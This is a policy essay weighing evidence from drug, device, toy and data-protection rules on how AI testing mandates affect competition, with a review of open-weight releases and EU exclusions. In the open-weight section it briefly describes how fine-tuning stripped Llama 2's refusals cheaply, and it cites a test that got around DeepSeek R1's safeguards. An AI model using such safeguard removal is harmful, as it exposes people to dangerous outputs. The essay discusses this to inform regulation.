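Until AI companies publish what SB 53 has cost them, the best evidence on how a testing rule changes competition comes from other industries. Economists have counted the firms and products that survived after governments required tests of medicines, medical devices and toys. The stronger studies are quasi-experiments. Researchers cannot assign a rule at random, so they look for one that reached some products earlier than others and compare the two groups. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, and researchers can check only whether their trends matched before it.

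### Generic drugs in Chile

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as an original drug whose patent has expired. Most rich countries require its maker to prove bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the copy at about the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Chile used to require only that generics be produced safely, and many patients distrusted the cheapest ones. Generics sold without a brand name cost about a sixth as much as branded generics but made up less than 30 percent of sales. After setting technical rules in 2009, the government required the test for one group of ingredients after another, reaching 167 ingredients by March 2018. The head of the drug agency said in 2012 that she had "no doubts that drug prices will decrease".

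Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre (2022), in *Quality Regulation and Competition*, followed 1,780 drugs in 115 markets, one for each active ingredient, from 2010 to 2017. The government set different deadlines for different ingredients, and it usually enforced them only when a drug's five-year licence came up for renewal. Two rival drugs could therefore face the same rule years apart. For each market, Atal and colleagues calculated a number T, which starts at 0 before the government's first order and reaches 1 when every generic has passed its renewal date. They then estimated

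outcome = β × T + market effect + month effect + error

The market effect removes permanent differences between ingredients, and the month effect removes shocks common to all of them. β is the effect of moving from no rule to a fully enforced one, provided that the government did not choose its dates because of trends in particular markets. That assumption is plausible because delays at testing laboratories set much of the timing.

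The rule cut the number of drugs on sale by 21 percent and raised the average price that patients paid by 13 percent. In markets with below-median revenue, the number of drugs fell by 30 percent and prices rose by 26 percent, while in larger markets the number of drugs fell by 13 percent. A test cost between $48,000 and $240,000 per drug, and the median drug earned $99,100 a year, so the maker of a typical drug had to spend six months to two and a half years of the drug's revenue to keep selling it.

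Critics of testing could fairly cite these numbers, but the rule was meant to remove some of the drugs that left. Atal and colleagues estimate that a third of unbranded generics and 4 percent of branded ones fell below the standard before the reform. Afterwards, patients valued the remaining unbranded generics more, and total sales did not change significantly. Using a model of what patients would pay and which firms would enter, they estimate that the reform made the country better off by $35 million to $63 million a year. Most of this gain came from removing poor drugs. The cost of the tests reduced the gain by driving out some good generics and raising prices further.

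The product losses and price rises are measured fairly directly from sales data. The welfare gain depends on the model, including its estimate of how many untested drugs were bad, which nobody observed. Even so, the findings match what both sides of the AI argument predict, since the rule reduced competition and still left buyers better off.

Atal and colleagues also simulated two gentler policies. Subsidising the tests offset much of the damage to competition, especially in small markets. Letting firms sell untested drugs without a certificate kept more generics on sale and helped consumers about as much as the mandatory standard, but total welfare was lower because firms spent more on entry and certification. Neither simulation included the delays that led the government to extend its deadlines repeatedly, which arose because manufacturers were slow to apply and laboratories could not test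 drugs fast enough.

### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and formal approval. Class II makers usually need only show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I makers just register. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, reported FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for the Class III route and $24 million for Class II.

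In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 types of device, including some soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to the lower Class II on its own initiative. He left out moves that manufacturers requested, because those manufacturers may have had new products ready. He compared each type with similar devices that stayed in their class, with devices for similar ailments, and with devices that the FDA moved only after 2015. The groups followed similar trends before the changes.

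After a move to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison. The number of companies making their first submission to the FDA rose by 600 percent, from one per device type every ten years to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced. To check whether large firms were creating subsidiaries, Rogers examined 20 companies that began making spinal implants after a change in 2008 and found that only one was a subsidiary.

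The percentages overstate the newcomers' importance. Fiedler, *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a Brookings economist's discussion of an earlier draft, notes that only about 30 percent of the additional devices came from new entrants, while the rest came from companies that had already dealt with the FDA. Easier rules therefore helped inexperienced companies most in proportion to their size, but established companies still supplied most of the new products.

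Some of the figures have also changed as the research developed. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reports that moving devices from Class III to Class II brought 1,000 percent more new manufacturers and cut the price of related procedures by about 35 percent. The 2025 draft puts the increase in new manufacturers at 600 percent and finds no clear price change, though only three of the 12 device types could be matched to procedures. It finds a 32 percent price fall after moves from Class II to Class I, based on 15 types, but that estimate shrinks by more than half when human coders, instead of a language model, match devices to procedures.

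The effect on safety depended on which barrier the FDA removed. Serious injuries did not change consistently after moves from Class III to Class II, although hospitalisations appear to have risen in Rogers's preferred comparison. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than he would otherwise have expected. He attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and once they lost it, an injury could cost them more. Large companies, which had more to lose, improved most. When the FDA eased the rules in 2015 for devices that no longer had this legal protection, safety did not improve.

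This partly supports Dickinson's preference for courts over testing before release, but only for companies that can pay damages. A start-up can go bankrupt instead, which is why Rogers suggests that regulators require small companies to carry liability insurance. The FDA also chose to deregulate devices that it already considered relatively safe. Among devices moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers estimates that safety tended to improve only for those that had existed for more than about 30 years. He calls review before sale "a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations". Frontier AI fits that category better than contact lenses do.

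### Small drug companies after 1962

In 1962, Congress began requiring American drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used productivity trends in Britain to estimate what would have happened to American companies without FDA regulation. He measured company size by research spending. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity", while the largest apparently benefited because weaker competition raised their sales.

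Thomas's finding is the closest historical match to the critics' prediction, since the leading firms gained from a rule that also applied to them. But he measured research output and sales, not whether small companies closed or new ones failed to appear. His result also depends on Britain being a good stand-in for an unregulated America, though Britain introduced its own safety checks on new drugs in the 1960s. The comparison is therefore between stricter and looser rules, and may understate the full effect of regulation. Still, the result fits the evidence on medical devices, where companies with little FDA experience gained most from lighter rules.

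### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its Fisher-Price subsidiary recalled more than two million toys in six recalls, amid a wider series of toy recalls over lead. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products for lead and other hazards. The law covered companies "big and small" that made products for children aged 12 and under, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*.

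The law made an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer owns but must protect from pressure by its own managers. Mattel had lobbied hard for this clause, Claims Journal (2009) reported, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approved seven of its laboratories before anyone else's. In 2010 the commission added four more, two of them Mattel's. In Compliance Magazine reported that there were then 11 firewalled laboratories and nearly 250 independent ones. Mattel therefore owned nine of the 11. The exception remained in use. *Accreditation of a Conformity Assessment Body Mattel* (DiMatteo, 2017) records a staff recommendation to approve a firewalled laboratory at Mattel's Mega Brands business.

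The cost of a test is easier to bear for a company that sells a million puzzles than for a workshop that sells 500, and the same applies to AI models. A company with thousands of products also has enough work to keep its own laboratory busy, so it does not have to wait for an outside one. The San Mateo Daily Journal drew the same contrast in its report on the 2010 approvals, noting that smaller companies were struggling with the cost of tests that Congress had required after Mattel's recalls.

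The exception that let Mattel do its own testing is a better candidate for regulatory capture than most examples in the AI debate, because a company asked for a clause, got it and benefited. Carpenter and Moss's strict test also requires the clause to have harmed the public, and the evidence for that is weak. The CPSC had concluded that Mattel's own testing would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory's, and it approved the 2010 laboratories by five votes to none. By September 2009 neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had had another lead recall. The exception was also open to competitors, although few of them could afford to use it.

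In 2011 Congress exempted very small makers, those with up to $1 million in annual sales, from some of the outside tests on products that they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer, but kept the tests for hazards such as lead paint. In the CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, businesses asked for more exemptions and more guidance on compliance. They also said that the commission's earlier measures, including an online guide to which rules apply to a product, the "Regulatory Robot", had reduced the burden on small firms. These are the opinions of businesses that took part in a consultation, and they don't show how many toy makers had closed before the relief arrived. The toy law is therefore better evidence of how large firms can obtain easier terms than of how a test affects entry.

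### Data protection in Europe

Like the AI laws, the GDPR applies to technology companies, leaves them to work out much of what compliance means, and allows fines based on worldwide revenue, but it does not require product tests. Enforcement began on May 25, 2018, two years after the EU adopted the law.

Websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising, host videos and measure traffic. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, using software that visited each site as if from France. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, which raised concentration by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained most. The shift came from the websites'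 own decisions rather than visitors' consent choices. Websites may have preferred large vendors because these offered better products or seemed legally safer.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels. Advertising was an exception, with 6 percent fewer links and 6.3 percent higher concentration than before the law. Regulators had criticised this part of the industry most, but they did not fine it until the end of 2020. Websites may have cut vendors because they were unsure how strictly the law would be enforced, then relaxed when enforcement did not follow. Some of the early cuts may also have been mistakes that websites corrected.

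Johnson and colleagues put most weight on the first week because they had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Vendor use had been growing for years, so a return to the May 2018 level could hide growth that the law had prevented. They also had no data on prices. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), keeps the 15 and 17 percent estimates. Other researchers who observed websites from the United States also found higher concentration and a dominant role for Google, while a study of connections between internet networks found no effect from the GDPR.

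In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47 percent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by almost as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have succeeded. Using a model, they estimate that consumers lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

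Nearly every app maker with European users had to follow the law, so there was no obvious comparison group. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google caused much of the fall in the number of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would start removing outdated apps, which it had never done on that scale. Nearly 117,000 apps vanished on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before enforcement began. So many developers are unlikely to have left independently on the same day. Apple's store, which had removed old apps all along, shrank by only about a tenth over the following quarters, much as it had before the law.

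This criticism applies more strongly to the removal of existing apps than to the fall in new ones. Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store, which a Google clean-up could not have caused. On both stores, however, the decline began in the second half of 2017. Developers who knew that the law was coming might well have stopped releasing new apps before it took effect, but a maturing market could have produced the same pattern.

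Their survey of 650 German developers suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Most (85 percent) reported administrative burdens, 48 percent extra costs and 36 percent a lack of knowledge about the details. Developers who had already left the industry could not answer, so the survey probably understates the damage. It is still good evidence that the law stopped some products, even if the estimate of a third is too high.

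Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in EU technology companies, according to a summary by Johnson and colleagues. Evidence on investment could be more relevant to AI than evidence on app counts, because a company that wants to train a frontier model needs outside money long before it has customers. But the GDPR might have lowered the revenue that investors expected from using personal data, as well as raising compliance costs. An AI testing rule would raise compliance costs without necessarily lowering expected revenue.

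### Firm size across the economy

Studies of one law cannot show whether regulation in general favours large firms. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2018) tried to answer that broader question using RegData, a database that counts the restrictions in federal regulations and assigns them to industries. They compared the growth of rules in each industry with the growth in its numbers of small and large firms over several decades. They concluded that small firms seem to have a harder time when regulation grows.

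The study covers far more of the economy than the GDPR papers, but it measures regulation crudely, by counting restrictions. A rule that exempts small firms can add as much to the count as one that applies to every firm. Regulators may also write more rules for industries that are already consolidating, and the study cannot fully separate this from an effect of the rules. The paper's publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, generally favours less regulation, which is a reason to check the method but does not make the result wrong.

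Research by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic on compliance costs by firm size across the US economy raises the possibility that the burden does not fall steadily as firms grow. There are good reasons to expect it to peak among mid-sized firms. The smallest firms are exempt from many rules and are rarely inspected, while the largest can spread the cost of a compliance department over huge sales. A company that has just outgrown its exemptions has neither advantage. If AI follows this pattern, an average for all "small firms" would understate the burden on companies just above an exemption threshold, where it would be heaviest.

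### How much carries over to frontier AI

The American AI laws differ from most of these rules in three ways that make them less likely to harm competition. The first is the cost of testing relative to revenue. In Chile, a test cost between 0.5 and 2.5 times the median drug's annual revenue. A $2 million testing budget would be a comparable burden only for a developer with annual revenue of about $0.8 million to $4 million. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, for which $2 million is at most 0.4 percent of revenue.

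The same $2 million would be 12 percent of revenue for a company that earned $17 million a year and barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. But such a company would be relying on investors' money, so its revenue would be a poor guide to what it could afford. The closest AI equivalent of a small Chilean drug maker is a European start-up with hardly any customers and a model trained using more than 10^25 operations.

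Exempting small producers also makes a large difference. Chile's rule and the original toy law applied to small producers too, and much of Chile's loss of drugs came in smaller markets. The thresholds in American AI laws exempt the developers most like those producers. The thresholds do not remove the whole effect, because Chile's larger markets still lost 13 percent of their drugs, and a challenger to OpenAI must eventually cross the thresholds.

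An exemption may also protect a small developer less than it appears to. After the GDPR, websites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, possibly because the large ones seemed legally safer. A hospital buying AI software might similarly prefer a company with a published safety framework and a yearly audit, even if the law exempts smaller developers from both. SB 53 does not require the hospital to check, so the pressure on small developers would be weaker than under the GDPR. It would be stronger in Europe if the hospital's supplier could become responsible for a model whose developer had stayed out of the EU.

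A third difference is that the FDA and Chile's regulator could keep a product off the market. Under SB 53, a developer can release its model once it has published what the law requires, without anyone approving the test results. The FDA evidence is therefore more relevant to the American AI Security Act, under which a first-time developer would have to wait for a government review. That evidence suggests that inexperience can hinder a company as much as lack of money. Published criteria and help with a company's first review might do more for newcomers than a lower fee.

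The danger to competition is greater in frontier AI because few companies could challenge the leading labs. Chile had about 15 drugs for each ingredient, counting different doses and forms separately, so a market could lose three drugs and still have many sellers. If a testing rule deterred one of the two or three companies able to challenge the leading AI labs, customers could lose a large part of the competition they might have had. The drug evidence also suggests that removing a bad product can be worth some lost competition, but the benefit went to the patients who bought the drugs. Market data would not show the benefit that dangerous capability evaluations bring to people outside the market.

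Economists may never be able to measure the effect of testing mandates on frontier developers as they did in Chile. Rogers had only 12 changes from Class III to Class II and needed special statistical methods to judge whether his results could be due to chance. A law that covers five or ten companies provides even less data, and one large funding round or new training method could hide its effect. Companies may also react before a law takes effect. Rogers allowed for this by counting patents from the date the FDA announced a change, usually two years before it took effect. A study of SB 53 should therefore start no later than September 2025, when Newsom signed it, rather than in January 2026, when it took effect.

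The best comparison may be among companies that train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They have to evaluate those models for systemic risk if they sell them in the EU, but have no obligations under the American laws. If many of them launched in the United States and stayed out of the EU, that would suggest the duty to evaluate was deterring them. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from those of the GDPR and the EU's other rules on digital services, which could also keep companies away.

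## Open-weight releases and regional availability since AI rules began

Some developers already keep models out of the EU, and the best-known cases are open-weight models whose licences exclude Europeans. Critics of AI regulation have a reasonable technical argument, because several common duties assume that a developer still controls its model after release. It is harder to show that those duties caused any particular exclusion, because most exclusions came before the duties applied and the same companies were already in disputes over European privacy and competition law.

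### Duties that assume control

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own or rented computers, so it can search its logs when something goes wrong, ban a user, correct a weakness for every customer at once or switch the model off. A developer that publishes weights loses these powers over copies that others download. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama, its older family of open-weight models, that it cannot see what people type into downloaded copies or what the copies produce.

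Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on examples of obedient answers can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, using one graphics processor. The model then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. The process is cheap because the model already has the knowledge, and the extra training only changes how it responds.

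| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Test the model with and without its safeguards | The same, plus versions that an outsider could make by further training |
| Publish a framework and results | Possible | Possible |
| Report incidents | The developer can look for them in its logs | The developer depends on what outsiders tell it |
| Correct a weakness | Update the model for everyone | Publish a new version; old copies remain |
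| Suspend or shut down | Switch off access | Stop distributing; downloaded copies keep working |

Testing before release matters more for open models because the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared them with closed models. It concluded that even these versions performed worse than its o3 model, which customers could already use. This kind of test needs more computing and specialist time than a test of the finished model, so a small open developer would pay more for testing than a closed rival of the same size.

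The same test result can also affect open and closed developers differently. If a test shows that a model without safeguards could help someone attack a water system, a closed developer can add monitoring, limit access to trusted customers and still sell the model. An open developer has to retrain the model or keep the weights private. An evaluation mandate that ties release to a danger threshold would therefore block more open models than closed ones, even if every developer took the same test. Supporters can reply that the difference in risk justifies this. In *Beyond the binary*, CFG, a Brussels think tank, proposes deciding case by case how open a model should be, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe.

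Duties that continue after release are the hardest to apply to open-weight models. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could make a developer stop distributing a model, but could not affect copies already on other people's machines. A law that held the developer responsible for those copies would come close to banning open release. Even SB 1047 did not go that far in its final text, and SB 53 and RAISE have no shutdown duty.

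### Where the EU's exemption ends

Under the AI Act, a provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

CEPS (2026) explains that the exemption ends when a model is classed as carrying systemic risk, and the full duties then apply whatever the licence. One of these, protecting the model from theft, makes little sense once anyone can download the weights, although it still matters before publication.

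Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model also does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use, restricts companies with many users or requires a separate paid licence for some uses. Llama does not qualify because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The exemption is therefore most useful to university groups and small developers with no plans to charge for a model. A start-up that gives its weights away but wants to earn money from large customers may lose the exemption.

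### Release dates beside legal dates

If the AI Act discouraged open releases, we would expect developers to have published fewer open-weight models, or kept more of them out of Europe, as its requirements approached or took effect. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), the Act entered into force in August 2024 and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. The table lists these and later legal dates alongside notable releases.

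| Date | Legal event | Release |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Meta publishes Llama 2 |
| August 1, 2024 | AI Act enters into force | |
| September 25, 2024 | | Llama 3.2; EU developers excluded from the image models |
| December 3, 2024 | | Tencent's HunyuanVideo; EU, UK and South Korea excluded |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek R1; Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.0, with the same exclusions as HunyuanVideo |
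| February 2, 2025 | First EU prohibitions apply | |
| April 2025 | | Llama 4; EU developers excluded |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties on new general-purpose models apply | |
| August 5, 2025 | | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| September 28, 2025 | | Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0; EU, UK and South Korea excluded |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect in California | |
| April 2026 | | Meta's Muse Spark, with closed weights |
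| July 18, 2026 | | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| August 2, 2026 | EU fines for general-purpose models become possible | |
| August 10, 2026 | | Meta's Muse Glimmer |
| October 15, 2026 | | Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| October 29, 2026 | | Mistral Large 4 |

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, three days after the EU duties began, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no regional limits. The timing is only weak evidence against critics of the rules, because OpenAI probably decided on the release for commercial reasons months earlier, and one company's choice is poor evidence about developers that gave up.

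### Licences that exclude Europeans

In July 2024, Meta announced that it planned to release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images or sound as well as text, but not in the EU. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It named no particular law in that statement.

Meta's later terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Europeans may still use finished products that contain the models. Meta's FAQ adds that a company based outside the EU may sell such products in Europe, and may even have its European staff build them. A start-up in Boston could therefore build a service on Llama 4 and sell it in Munich, but a Munich start-up could not build the same service. Whatever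 Meta's reason, the restriction hurts small European developers but not their foreign competitors.

Some journalists blamed the AI Act for Meta's exclusion of the EU. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the Act's transparency and compliance requirements motivated the decision. That is possible, since a company may try to avoid a law that it expects to apply soon. But a general-purpose model that was on the EU market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so releasing Llama 4 in Europe in April 2025 would not have created an immediate duty to evaluate it.

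The AI Act's testing duty does not explain well which models Meta withheld from Europe. Meta said that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* notes that Meta still made this model available in Europe because it processed only text. Two months later, Meta released Llama 3.2 and excluded Europeans from its image models, which were much smaller. A company trying to escape the duty to test would more plausibly have withheld the larger model and released the smaller ones.

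Privacy law explains the pattern better. In May 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, opposed the plan, and the company paused it, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Personal information is harder to remove from photographs than from text, which could explain why Meta treated the image models differently. But Meta's licences don't exclude the UK, which kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU. The reason could be that the AI Act doesn't apply there, or that British regulators settled their dispute with Meta sooner.

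Tencent's (2025) licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent had used the same sentence in its licences for HunyuanVideo in December 2024 and a 3D generator in January 2025. The UK has no law like the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole list. All three places have strict privacy laws, and the models generate pictures and video, so privacy or copyright might explain the exclusions. Tencent may also have copied a cautious clause from one licence to the next.

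Hobbyists have to interpret these clauses without a lawyer. On a forum for users of image-generation software, Arunderan asks in *Hunyuan License?* whether somebody living in the EU may use HunyuanVideo at all, or publish and sell the results. He had heard a rumour that a well-known video maker had taken down a clip because of the licence. People like him may avoid a model even where nobody would enforce the exclusion, and this effect would not appear in a count of releases.

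### Which law companies blamed

AI rules do not explain every delay to closed products either. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed several delayed launches and linked Apple's to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their services to rivals, and it does not cover the testing of AI models. Meta also left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of a trial that used facial recognition to verify people's identities. Texas and Illinois have their own laws on biometric data, so this was plainly a privacy problem.

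Press reports often combine delays that may have different causes. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) blames AI rules in its headline for delays at Google, Meta and Apple. According to a copy of the article on Digitpatrox, Meta's chatbot reached the EU about 18 months after its American launch, and Google's AI summaries in search arrived nine months late. But Apple attributed delays to its AI features to the Digital Markets Act. Consumer groups responded that some delay was acceptable in exchange for privacy and safety, which doesn't establish how much of the delay the AI Act caused.

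The most systematic study is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by GovAI, a British research organisation. GovAI listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compared their availability in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay.

Of the releases, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 percent reached the UK late or never. Those shares equal about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases that GovAI examined appear to count the two markets separately. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing, limited language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data.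 Models that handled images, audio or video met more trouble than text models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Between January and May 2026, when the duties on general-purpose models already applied, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This counts against the claim that a testing mandate drives models out of Europe, at least for the largest American companies. The finding is weaker for the period since August 2026, when fines became possible, and does not cover small developers. Markeviciute (2026) concludes in a press report on the study, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that the AI Act's effect "is yet to be seen".

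The delays have rarely kept Europeans from using the best model. GovAI found only one such case in the EU and none in the UK. In 2024 Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus through its chat website while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. Developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the first day, so a start-up could have built on it without delay, although its staff could not use the website.

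The study's main weakness is that it relies on companies' public explanations. A company that postpones a launch because the product is unfinished may prefer to blame EU regulation, which also helps its lobbying. Another may not disclose legal problems. GovAI's technical reports do not go through formal peer review, and other researchers might classify some of the 68 cases differently, but the count of zero for early 2026 does not depend on those classifications.

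### Who signed the Code of Practice

By August 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta had declined, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Mistral, a French company and Europe's leading open-weight developer, also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

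The list of signatories partly fits the critics' account. The three leading closed labs signed a code that expects safety evaluations and outside testing, while Meta, the largest Western publisher of open weights, refused. But Mistral, which also publishes open weights, signed, and it would have had a strong reason to refuse if the Code were unworkable for open developers. This is only weak evidence that the Code is workable for them, because a French company cannot avoid the Act and may value good relations with the Commission more than Meta does.

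### Meta's retreat and return

In April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta released Muse Spark, its best model and its first new one in a year, without the weights. *Life After Llama* describes this as a turn away from the company's open strategy. The timing helped the critics' case, but Meta had reasons besides regulation. It had spent heavily on a new research group, and a closed model lets a company sell access and hide its methods from competitors.

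Meta changed course four months later. On August 10, eight days after the EU gained the power to fine, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that the model is multimodal and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Meta therefore gave European developers a multimodal model with no regional limit, which it had refused to do in 2024 and 2025. Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, so probably only the lighter EU duties apply to it. Its release doesn't show how Meta would treat a model that had to undergo systemic-risk evaluations in Europe.

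Meta published Muse Spark Open in October and called it the most capable American open-weight model. It has 816 billion parameters, about 42 billion of which are active at a time, and two powerful desktop computers can run it together. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open. It also evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its own framework and judged that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement mentions limits on commercial use but no regional limits.

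Meta's release shows that a company subject to SB 53 can evaluate a large model and still publish its weights. It also shows why a deadline for publishing the results is useful. Meta released detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report soon afterwards. If outside researchers use the full report to find a serious weakness in the model, Meta can fix its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

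Observers gave commercial reasons for Meta's return to open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to recover momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, calls the strategy a way to distribute AI on hardware that Meta does not control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Washington should remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete", citing access to training data as one disadvantage. If commercial motives explain why Meta opened its models, they may also explain why it closed them, and neither decision is good evidence about the effects of testing laws.

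### Mistral and the Chinese labs

Mistral is the developer most exposed to EU law. On October 6, 2026, it offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on October 29, after three more weeks of training had improved the model's coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral emphasises that it trained the model in Europe.

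Mistral does not state in its documents whether the model counts as carrying systemic risk, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If it does, Mistral must meet the full duties. Otherwise, the licence probably still disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption, because companies must buy a separate licence to offer it as a service. This restriction protects Mistral's sales and has no obvious connection to safety rules.

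Mistral also claims that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyberattack requests, the best result among open models in its own tests. It concedes that the model could still make real attacks easier. Further training could lower the published model's refusal rate, as happened with Llama 2. A regulator would learn more from testing how well the model performs with the refusals removed.

European law did not stop Mistral, Europe's largest open developer, from publishing its largest model, but Mistral is not representative of start-ups. It raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and can afford evaluations that would use up much of a small company's budget.

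Chinese laboratories have published open models throughout this period. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) traces three years of releases from Llama 2 to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on July 18, 2026. On one widely used index, Mistral claims first place only among Western open models, and Chinese models score higher. Foreign developers without European offices are hard to fine, so the Chinese developers' success does not show that the rules are harmless. CEPS says these models also have weaker safeguards, and cites a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which users could easily get around those of DeepSeek's R1.

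Critics can therefore argue that rules binding only Western developers will leave the open-weight market to companies that regulators cannot reach. The dates give this argument limited support. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied and a year before SB 53 took effect, so Chinese developers began to catch up without help from either law. A testing mandate could still slow American or European developers trying to overtake them.

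### How far open models trail

Epoch AI measures the gap between closed and open models in months. If a closed model reached a certain score in January and the first open model matched it in April, the gap would be three months. In October 2025 Epoch put the average at about three months, and a later estimate raised it to about four. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated about a year.

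The gap grew by about a month after testing rules began, as critics might expect, but that is too small a change to attribute to the law, because a single release can lengthen or shorten the gap. The measure also follows only the best open model from any country, so the gap might not change at all if every American developer stopped releasing its weights and China's Moonshot carried on as before. Separate figures for American, European and Chinese open models would show whether the developers subject to the rules were falling further behind.

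### The June 2026 suspension

The most abrupt withdrawal of the period came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. No testing law was involved. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

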